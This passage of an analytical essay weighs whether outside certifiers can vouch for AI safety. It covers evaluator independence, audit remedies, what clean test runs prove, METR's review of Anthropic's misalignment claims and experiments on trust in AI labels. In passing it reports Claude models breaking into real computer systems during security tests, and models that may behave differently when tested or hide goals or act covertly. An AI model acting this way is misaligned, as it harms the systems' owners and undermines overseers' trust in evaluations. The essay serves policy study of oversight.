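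His evidence shows connections, but not that any evaluator softened a finding. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that such ties don't always prevent criticism. He replies that independence also depends on perception, and he quotes the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. It is a good test, and it could apply to Accenture too. A donor who owns shares in many AI companies probably has less influence over an evaluator than a client that can dismiss it, but the donor's interest is harder for the public to see.

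The White House accord requires an "independent" auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify which of these ties are acceptable. Under it, Anthropic could name Accenture, METR or both. Desai objects that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit their work to outside review. Her own firm sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her criticism is correct and can easily be checked against the text.

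### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and among the weakest. According to Martin's summary, people can't properly allow for a conflict they have been told about, and disclosure may even make the adviser more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20 if their conflict was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. Disclosure may still help regulators and journalists, who have more practice at using it.

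*Pooled funding and random assignment* have the best evidence, although the Gujarat experiment tested them only together with repeat checks and better pay. The money shouldn't be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a moderate-assurance audit is $1 million, so at that price Anthropic's $200 million a year would pay for 200. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and an outside board could choose the evaluators. American listed companies already pay a levy that supports the board overseeing their auditors, though they still pay the auditors directly.

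Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Developers would also object to showing their secrets to an evaluator they hadn't vetted. A board could let developers reject an evaluator for a specific security reason but keep the final choice for itself. Evaluators would still gain little from a reputation for leniency.

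*Bans on other services* would deal directly with a case like Accenture's. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if someone in a top finance job there had worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The evidence that consulting had damaged audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. That year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. A ban is still fairly easy to justify for AI, because it does the public little harm as long as other competent evaluators exist. The EU's AI Act already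 forbids notified bodies from doing consultancy work that could compromise their independence.

*Rotation* looks weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop the false reports, probably because the factory still chose the next auditor. American law makes the lead audit partner step aside after five years. Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea. Rotating individual evaluators could limit the friendships that worry Chiodo, but rotating whole organisations would waste a lot of hard-won knowledge about each developer's systems, and there are few organisations to rotate.

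*A right to publish* makes a softened finding easier to detect, though no experiment has tested this. In its letter, the Forum asks for public release after a time-limited redaction process, and for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. METR's terms at Anthropic meet part of this request. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". The right also doesn't help if an evaluator's judgement has already drifted, because the evaluator will publish that judgement in good faith.

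*Liability* gives victims a claim against a careless assessor, and the PIP rulings show that courts can impose it even when the victims never had a contract with the certifier. But the Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud came to light and about 20 years after PIP began using industrial silicone. In the bond model, liability increases what a certifier loses if it is exposed, but doesn't make exposure more likely or quicker. It would do more if combined with repeat tests like Gujarat's, which could reveal a careless evaluator within weeks. But an evaluator, like a developer, can lose no more than it owns, and a small nonprofit facing unlimited claims might refuse to do the work. A law could cap the liability of evaluators who followed a published method and remove the cap for those who hid or ignored what they found.

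## Whether existing tests can measure new AI risks

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest, a fair fee and the right to publish can't vouch for something that nobody knows how to measure. Testing houses earned their reputations on products whose dangers engineers could reproduce in a laboratory. If nobody can reproduce an AI model's dangers in the same way, those reputations give the public less reason to trust the testing houses' claims about AI.

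### A toaster and a general-purpose model

A laboratory that tests toasters starts with a list of the ways they hurt people, which is nearly complete after a century of accidents. The engineers can also cause each danger on purpose. Instead of waiting for the one toaster in 100,000 that jams by accident, they jam the lever so that the toaster can't switch itself off, leave it running, and see whether anything nearby catches fire.

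The pass mark for an appliance's electrical safety test is based on how current affects people. Most people begin to feel a current through the hand at about one milliamp, and at around ten their muscles may tighten so that they can't let go. Standards for hand-held appliances therefore typically limit the current that can leak out to less than one milliamp. After a toaster passes, the factory keeps making the same design, and a toaster in someone's kitchen five years later is still much like the one tested.

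General-purpose AI models differ from toasters in all of these ways. Nobody has a full list of the hazards, because people can ask a model for almost anything and a new model may have abilities its developer didn't plan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection live. A certifier working from a list of ways that customers might misuse Claude would have had no reason to examine these tests.

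Testers also can't reproduce the worst hazards, so they use stand-ins. To measure how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, they use exam questions about viruses or harmless laboratory work with similar steps. Somebody then has to argue that scores on the stand-in reflect the real danger. Models can also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

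Pass marks for AI aren't tied to a known level of harm, as limits in milliamps are for electric shock. If a model's score on the virus questions rises from 70 to 80 per cent, nobody knows how many more people are likely to die, or whether anyone is. Developers set their own danger thresholds and sometimes change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may well be better, but a certifier would have had to decide whether to use them or the old ones.

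Finally, the product changes after the test, and a safeguard can stop covering what it should without the developer noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the security side of the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. The gap affected its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. During those months, any outsider who assumed the classifier was fully working would have been wrong.

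### What a thousand clean trials prove

Running more trials helps with some of these problems, but less than one might expect. The 3-in-n rule from the first section comes from a short calculation. Suppose a certifier gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. If the agent's real chance of failing on any one task is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The certifier can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The limit is where

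(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The agent might therefore still fail on up to about 0.3 per cent of tasks, or 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate could also be zero, and the certifier cannot tell from this test.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Failures that would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
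| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.0003% | 3 |

Whether 3,000 failures are too many depends on the kind of failure. A shop could tolerate 3,000 wrong refunds, but 3,000 successful attacks on hospitals would be unacceptable.

Tests can also easily miss a rare flaw. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Over a million tasks in use, the agent would do it about 100 times.

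These figures assume a fair sample, which is hard to get. A tester might write 1,000 hostile prompts by thinking of 20 tricks and wording each in 50 ways. If the agent either resists every version of a trick or falls for every version, the tester has in effect run only 20 trials. Even if the agent resists all 20 tricks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. A developer can also spoil the sample by fixing the failures a test found and then running the same test again. The agent may get a perfect result the second time only because the developer knew the prompts, so a fair retest needs new ones.

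Anthropic's search for its break-ins shows how large a real check can need to be. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, and found three of the four incidents. It had missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and it found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse.

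Anthropic deliberately included a great many transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. Claude, the reviewer, found all four known break-ins. A reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would do that only once in 16 attempts, so Claude probably misses fewer than half of break-ins like these. It may be worse at spotting subtler misconduct, and a certifier that relied on one model to check another would need to measure how much the checking model misses.

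### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August report, Anthropic argues for a claim that trials alone can't establish. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with goals its developer didn't intend might do serious damage. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The argument rests on eight main claims, most of which use words such as "unlikely" and "low". The third is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way the company trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of the four are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are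 only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

The main claim is stronger than any of the claims supporting it, which is reasonable only if those claims add separate evidence. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model is misaligned, and each of four lines of evidence alone would cut the odds to 1 to 3, a 25 per cent chance. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1 per cent. If all four would be wrong for the same reason, such as the model being clever enough to hide its goals, the reader should stay at 25 per cent. There is no agreed way to measure how independent the lines of evidence are.

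In October, Jurkovic and colleagues did what they called a "relatively lightweight" review of this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and put much less weight on the safeguards around the models or the training meant to give them good goals.

The reviewers found Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

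Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers the review under a heading that says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A certification mark would have conveyed only that the risk is low. The questions about methodology matter more for the future, because a conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities stops being true when those abilities grow. Anthropic's own report lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models might already be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

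AI models are becoming more capable, and testers are finding their abilities harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported both trends in METR's evaluations of public models a month after the misalignment review. METR's hardest software tasks had become too easy in June, and so had Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August. Once tests are too easy, testers can no longer call a model safe because it isn't capable enough to do harm.

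Testers can write harder tasks. METR's June progress report (2026) describes some, including open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also developed a test called MirrorCode with the research group Epoch AI, in which agents must rebuild complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can already complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Measuring human performance on such long tasks is expensive, so each new round of testing is likely to cost more than the last.

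METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report shows another difficulty with certifying a model on its release day. Part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research came from a survey of people who used it. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed partly because of evidence that a certifier at launch would not have had. The model had been in use for some time, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a major field of research.

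Even with greater access, evaluators still have to use judgement. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's private data for its November study of research speed, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to METR, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### The argument that a mark is premature

Some experts think it is too early to talk of auditing and verifying AI safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues this about loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She says AI companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are no settled methods for telling whether a model might try to undermine human control.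 A good score on a behavioural test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that test.

She concludes that outside investigators should, for now, behave more like scientists than auditors. They should think of ways a model could be dangerous, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. Publication would also show which evaluators do careful work and let companies copy each other's safety methods. Shared standards could follow once people agreed on the facts.

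Her argument is about verification in general, but it applies even more strongly to marks, because a mark on a website can't include doubts the way a report can. Krywko notes that no standard defines a rigorous audit of a frontier model, so two marks might rest on completely different work.

A premature mark can also make people less safe by making them less careful. Suppose nurses check an AI system's advice and catch 90 per cent of its dangerous errors. The hospital then buys a certified version, the nurses relax, and they catch only half. The share of dangerous errors that reach patients rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Patients are worse off unless the certified version makes at most a fifth as many dangerous errors as the old one.

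An early certification mark may also be hard to improve. Companies that have paid for it will not want stricter criteria that they might fail, and developers will train their products to meet the existing ones. This objection is less certain than the others. eBay tightened the criteria for its seller badge and took it away from more than half the sellers who had it, although it wasn't charging them for the badge.

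### Narrow claims with an expiry date

People who want certification now can answer that the sceptics are thinking of the claims that are hardest to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that proposals for outside assessment range from checks on simple systems with one well-defined use to tests of complex systems with many uses and possible harms. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how often the software misses a tumour, which testers can measure without a theory of loss of control.

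A useful certificate for an AI agent might make specific claims that a buyer could check, such as "In November, version 4.2, with access to customer orders but not payments, resisted 3,000 attacks of the kinds listed here. This certificate expires on 28 February, or earlier if the model or its tools change."

Reports of failures after release would correct many of the errors that remain after testing. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and the certifier tested it on 1,000. If it fails at the highest rate consistent with the test results, about 0.3%, it will fail about 30 times a day. The company should notice almost at once, and a certifier that receives its incident reports could suspend the certificate that week. Without the reports, the agent would fail about 2,700 times before a 90-day certificate expired.

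In its June report, METR similarly judged regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a single assessment at each model release. Regular checks could have shortened the eleven-month classifier gap, provided the assessors tested the classifier and didn't just read about it.

The reply is convincing for frequent, visible failures that people can correct, but weak for catastrophes, where the first incident report may come too late. Sampling real use has a similar weakness. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to observe models when they show no sign of detecting that they are being observed, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". An expiry date limits how long a wrong certificate lasts, but it doesn't make an untestable claim any easier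 to test at renewal.

### Which claims an assessor can support

It therefore makes more sense to consider certification claim by claim than for AI as a whole. The table sorts some typical claims by the assurance a competent and honest assessor could offer today.

| Claim | What an assessor can offer today |
|---|---|
| This version of an agent resisted a stated number of attacks of listed kinds | A certificate with an expiry date |
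| This system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 tumours in patients like those in the sample | A certificate for those patients |
| An operator can stop the system at any time | A certificate, after trying it under the conditions of use |
| The company ran every test its safety framework promised | An audit of its process |
| Staff investigate warnings from the monitoring system promptly | An audit of its process |
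| The company limits who can copy the model | An audit of its process, with attempts to break in |
| The model has no hidden goals | An opinion, but no certificate |
| The model can't help a novice make a biological weapon | An opinion, but no certificate |
| The risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low | An opinion, but no certificate |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a form of process audit. UL 3115 could support claims like the first three if the assessors tested the product as well as reviewing its documents.

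A single danger can involve all three kinds of claim. For biological weapons, a certifier could measure how many of 3,000 known dangerous requests a filter blocks. An auditor could check that the company regularly tests the filter and would notice a gap in it. Neither could certify that nobody will ever get dangerous help from the model, because that depends on requests nobody has thought of and on how much the answers would help someone in a real laboratory.

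Experiments can likewise test only part of Anthropic's case on misalignment. An outsider could plant examples of bad behaviour among the records of its AI agents and count how many the company's monitoring catches. But no experiment could confirm the seventh of the eight claims, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, because the experiment would have to include the threats the company missed. Experts can only read the analysis and try to think of threats it missed.

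Claims can move up the table as methods improve. An assessor could certify more about dangerous abilities if researchers showed, over several generations of models, that models with low scores on particular tests also gave people little real help with harmless versions of the dangerous tasks. The kind of research Cotra wants would supply some of that evidence. Claims about hidden goals will probably take longer to move up, because researchers would need a way to distinguish a model that has no hidden goals from one that conceals them well.

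Until then, a signed opinion that gives reasons suits the last three claims better than a certification mark. METR could agree that the risk was low and explain in the same document why it didn't trust the methods, so readers could see that it might not agree about the next model.

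## Whether the public cares who certifies

A signed opinion that gives reasons helps the people who read it, but most users of an AI product will see no more than a logo and a name. The case for letting UL or KPMG vouch for AI depends on whether the name matters to these users. If they trust any neat badge, a start-up with a well-designed one can reassure them as well as UL can. If they respond to the name, a famous certifier could win their trust whether its test was careful or careless.

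Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on AI labels, meaning any signs about an AI system's trustworthiness, including graded ones. Almost all the products and most of the labels were imaginary, so the results are better evidence about labels in general than about certifiers' reputations.

### Whether a label raises trust

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more so for serious uses such as hiring than for everyday ones such as recommending music. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy, but that worries about how well the AI worked were harder to address. That is a problem for safety certificates, which are mostly about how the AI behaves.

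*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports some much larger effects from three experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label that the researchers had invented, with a short explanation, and the rest saw no label. The third experiment added other systems, including one that recommended music. The table shows how many points the label added on seven-point scales.

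| Experiment and label | Participants | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its good intentions | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128, found through social media and direct messages | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 across all groups, found the same way | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second, label listing seven principles | As above | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
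| Third, label listing seven principles | 846, recruited to represent the UK population | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The same detailed label added 2.63 points to trust in competence in the second experiment and 0.79 in the third. The third is the better guide, because people who answer a researcher's direct message may guess what the researcher hopes to find. The smaller effect is still large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

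The wording of the third experiment may have inflated the label's effect, though. Everyone read that a labelled system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", and the comparison group also read that their system had not received a label, which real companies seldom announce. These statements could have led participants to score the labelled system higher even if they had little trust in a certifier.

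In this experiment, the label worked about equally well for music recommendations and job applications, unlike in Scharowski and his colleagues' survey. De Almeida's team suggest that people use the label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already accounted for the risk. If so, a certifier could check a hiring system as lightly as a music app and still earn it about as much trust.

A German experiment named a real institution as the certifier and found no effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Three of the four groups had an AI adviser called FinBot. The first group was told nothing about FinBot's quality, the second read that TÜV AI.Lab had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed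 it would respect clients' preferences. The fourth group had a human adviser.

| | No information | TÜV certificate | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in FinBot (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

The certificate group trusted FinBot slightly less than the group with no information. With about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit, but a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these figures rules out an increase of more than about 0.1 points. The German and British results therefore conflict, and small samples can't explain the difference.

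The researchers also ask in their title whether proof is "decisive for investment behavior". The differences in investment were not statistically significant. The median participant with a proven adviser invested €15,000 more, which could suggest that people act on assurances even when they report no extra trust, but the TÜV certificate didn't raise the median and the money was imaginary. The experiment is at most a reason to measure behaviour as well as opinions.

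One possible reason for the missing effect is that the certificate stated its limits. Participants read that TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure FinBot worked correctly. Few advertisers would include that warning. If it cancelled the effect of the TÜV name, a certificate that states its limits may reassure far fewer people than a vague one. This is a guess, because no group saw the certificate without the warning.

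News about results had a much stronger effect than any assurance. At the end, half the participants read that their adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, although participants were told that the result was partly due to the market. One good or bad run is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Chatbot users may likewise pay more attention to their own pleasant conversations than to a certificate.

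Wischnewski and colleagues also found no effect in a 2024 experiment on AI seals. They suggested that a seal helps a product people doubt but adds nothing once people trust the product enough. This might explain why a label helped a hiring system, but de Almeida's team found a similar effect for entertainment recommendations, which participants already thought more competent. The wording around the label seems a more likely explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

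People say certificates matter to them. Tausch and her colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. But an investor can believe this and still ignore the certificate when deciding how much to invest.

### What people assume about products without a label

A voluntary label also affects the products that don't have one. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that graded their data security as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the grade, and people trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with the intermediate grade.

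Pfeuffer (2026) found the same pattern with a broader label in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. This time, 100 German speakers saw a traffic light for overall trustworthiness, based on seven criteria from a European Commission expert group. A green light raised trust and the intention to use a product, and people would pay more for a better colour. Advertising slogans did not affect trust. Unlabelled products again scored close to those with a yellow light.

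Participants knew the seven criteria but not the thresholds or how the criteria were combined into a colour. Pfeuffer had in fact assigned the colours at random. People who knew more about AI followed the colours more closely, trusting green products more and red ones less. Knowledge of AI seems to have made people better at using the label without making them more suspicious of it.

Bad developers benefit when buyers assume that an unlabelled product is middling. Suppose equal numbers of developers would earn red, yellow and green labels, and buyers value those products at 1, 2 and 3 and an unlabelled one at 2. If the scheme is voluntary, only the green developers gain by applying. The unlabelled products are then half red and half yellow, so they are worth 1.5 on average, but buyers still value them at 2.

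If buyers worked this out, the yellow developers would apply too, and everyone would know that an unlabelled product was red. Celik and Strausz assume that buyers reason this way in their example of a certifier that tests nothing, where a product without the mark sells for nothing. Pfeuffer's participants didn't, though they had no real market to learn from. A compulsory label would solve the problem because a developer with a red light couldn't hide it.

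De Almeida's team found that a label on one product can slightly lower trust in another without one. In their third experiment, everyone also rated a second, unlabelled system. People rated its competence at 3.92 if their other system had a label and 4.21 if they saw no labels. Intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower among those who had seen a label, but their trust in its good intentions was not clearly lower.

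This effect is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and participants again read an explicit statement that the second system had no label. The effect would give developers some reason to apply for a certificate, but it would also hurt a careful small company that couldn't afford one or was still waiting for its assessment. The researchers warn that slow or biased certification would make this harm worse.

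### Governments, charities and companies as certifiers

So far the certifier has been a TÜV lab or an unnamed foundation, or has not been specified. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (European Journal of Marketing, 2024), Blösser and Weihrauch compared four kinds of certifier. They asked 404 people, recruited to represent the British population, how much they would approve of a given certifier for eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to reading medical images. Each person judged only one kind of certifier, and everyone read that it would test the AI against the same international principles.

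| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, declaring that it meets an industry standard | 4.17 |

The government did significantly better as a certifier than a commercial certifier or a self-declaration, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because it had the lowest trust in government of the European countries they considered, which made it a hard test for government certification. The preference appeared for health and public safety but not for finance or social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that British people may be used to public bodies regulating the first two.

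The bottom of the table shows that people, on average, approved of a commercial third party no more than of a company vouching for itself. This is awkward for UL and KPMG, because independence is the reason to hire an outside firm. People may have reasoned that both kinds of certifier are motivated by profit. They may also have misunderstood self-declaration, as Blösser and Weihrauch suggest, and imagined something like an internal ethics board.

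The experiment was too small to settle finer questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each. With d at 0.4, that is 98, about the size of these groups. A true difference of 0.2 between charities and commercial certifiers would probably have escaped notice. When Blösser and Weihrauch combined the groups, the two non-profit kinds did beat the two for-profit kinds, by 4.63 to 4.18.

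People's preferences also depend on whether an institution is developing AI or inspecting it. Blösser and Weihrauch cite a 2019 survey of 2,000 Americans that found less trust in the government to develop AI than in technology companies or university researchers. In a 2021 survey of 6,054 people in five countries, by KPMG and the University of Queensland, governments and commercial organisations were among the least trusted to develop AI. Someone can reasonably distrust the government to develop AI and still prefer it as an inspector.

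AI practitioners are also divided. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners a label, modelled on the EU's energy label, that graded image-recognition models on accuracy, energy use and similar qualities. Many wanted a central, official or independent body to issue it but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias or manipulation, and one pointed out that an authority could take bribes.

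Others preferred self-certification with open software that anyone could use to rerun the grading. One start-up founder said he would rather test the models himself. The researchers recruited some of these people through their own contacts, and most could build or train a model, so they don't represent the public. But their answers suggest that a certifier's name matters less to people who can repeat its work. Ordinary users can't repeat it, and neither can outsiders when the evidence for a frontier model is secret.

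### What the polls ask

Polls have much larger samples than these experiments, but the answers people give depend heavily on the options offered. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a national survey that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technology. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers 1,690 adults polled on 18 and 19 June 2026. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025.

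Two other polls come from organisations with a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. *AI Governance* reports a 2026 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. In the table, quotation marks show exact wording and the rest is paraphrased.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests on AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
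| Verasight | Do you support requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Verasight | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Sargent and colleagues | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (advanced AI systems) | "None of the above" was the most common single answer |
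| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develops? | Scientific organisations and national regulators ranked above AI companies |
| Fathom | Should decisions about AI be shared, or left to companies? | Shared 53%, companies 35% |

Only the first three questions are about judging safety. The Gallup percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently choose several testers, and many did. Independent experts were by far the most popular choice, but more than a third also wanted each company to test its own systems.

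Verasight's 89 per cent looks overwhelming partly because the question offered four degrees of support and opposition but no "don't know" option. When the same poll asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model, it let them avoid choosing, and 56 per cent did. That question left out independent experts, the most popular choice in Gallup's poll. Most Americans seem to like the idea of an outside check without having an opinion about who should do it.

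RAND's survey had similar results. 78 per cent of respondents rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 per cent rated it 10. But when they were then asked who should run advanced AI, which is a bigger job than testing it, more chose "None of the above" than any institution on the list. Sargent and colleagues read that answer as mostly meaning "no opinion". More than half of those who did choose a listed option picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

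The polls may also overstate public trust in assessors. Gallup found that people preferred independent experts to the government by 24 points, while Blösser and Weihrauch found that people preferred the government to a commercial third party. Differences between countries may explain some of this, but the wording probably matters too. An accounting firm that tests a model could call itself an independent expert, but it would also be a commercial third party. To measure trust in current practice more fairly, pollsters could ask whether people trust "a firm that the AI company chooses and pays".

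Verasight's poll suggests that such a question would get a less favourable answer. In it, 43 per cent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The White House accord leaves the companies to write the standards that their auditors will use.

Support for checking seems to hold when polls mention some of its costs. In Gallup's poll, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Fathom's *New Poll* describes asking about verification "even if it slows innovation" and making people choose between competing aims. Its results were closer when the question involved American leadership. People preferred international coordination of very advanced AI to full American control by 49 to 41 per cent.

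### Telling a real mark from an invented one

A certifier's reputation can protect the public only if people recognise its mark and notice fakes. The experiments on AI labels offer only indirect evidence of whether people do this. De Almeida's team raised trust with an invented label from an unnamed foundation. The TÜV certificate in the robo-adviser study was also fictitious, because TÜV AI.Lab was not certifying AI systems at the time. Participants could not have checked either label, and the researchers didn't ask them to.

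Research on online shopping suggests that people also misread genuine marks. Tausch and colleagues cite studies in which shoppers relied too much on web seals and misunderstood them. In one from 1999, Houston and Taylor looked at WebTrust, a seal that American and Canadian accountants' bodies had created for online shops. The seal covered security and business practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Customers could easily make the same mistake with an accountant's mark on an AI agent, taking a report on controls as a promise about the agent's behaviour.

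A proper test of recognition has to allow for guessing. Suppose researchers show people a real mark beside a fake and 60 per cent choose the right one. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest guess, then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.6, which gives k = 0.2

Only a fifth of them could really tell the marks apart. A survey that shows people only a fake has a similar weakness. If 40 per cent say they recognise the fake, the meaning of that figure depends on how many recognise the real mark. The real mark is far more familiar than the forgery if 90 per cent recognise it, but barely more familiar if only 45 per cent do.

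Public recognition of AI-specific marks is probably close to zero, since UL issued its first certificates under UL 3115 only in March 2026. Many people will know the letters UL from a phone charger without knowing whether UL assesses AI. A forger would therefore do better to copy an old mark than a new one. Anyone who checked an online directory of certificates would spot the forgery, but probably few people would check, since hardly any eBay buyers looked at the detailed ratings behind a seller's badge.

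### An experiment that names the certifier

None of these experiments compares a famous certifier with an unknown one on the same AI claim. Tausch and colleagues used TÜV's name but did not compare it with another certifier's. Blösser and Weihrauch named KPMG as an example of a commercial certifier in a pilot study with 302 people, then dropped the name because participants might have associations with it. An experiment on reputation needs to keep those associations, because they are what an old institution would bring to AI.

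One could run it like this:

1. Everyone reads about the same imaginary AI agent, which pays household bills, and the same claim that it won't send money to fraudsters.
2. The researchers vary who vouches for the claim: UL Solutions, METR, an invented laboratory with a plausible name, or the developer.
3. They also vary the work behind it. Half the participants read that the assessors made 3,000 attempts to trick the agent and all failed. The other half read that the assessors reviewed the developer's documents.
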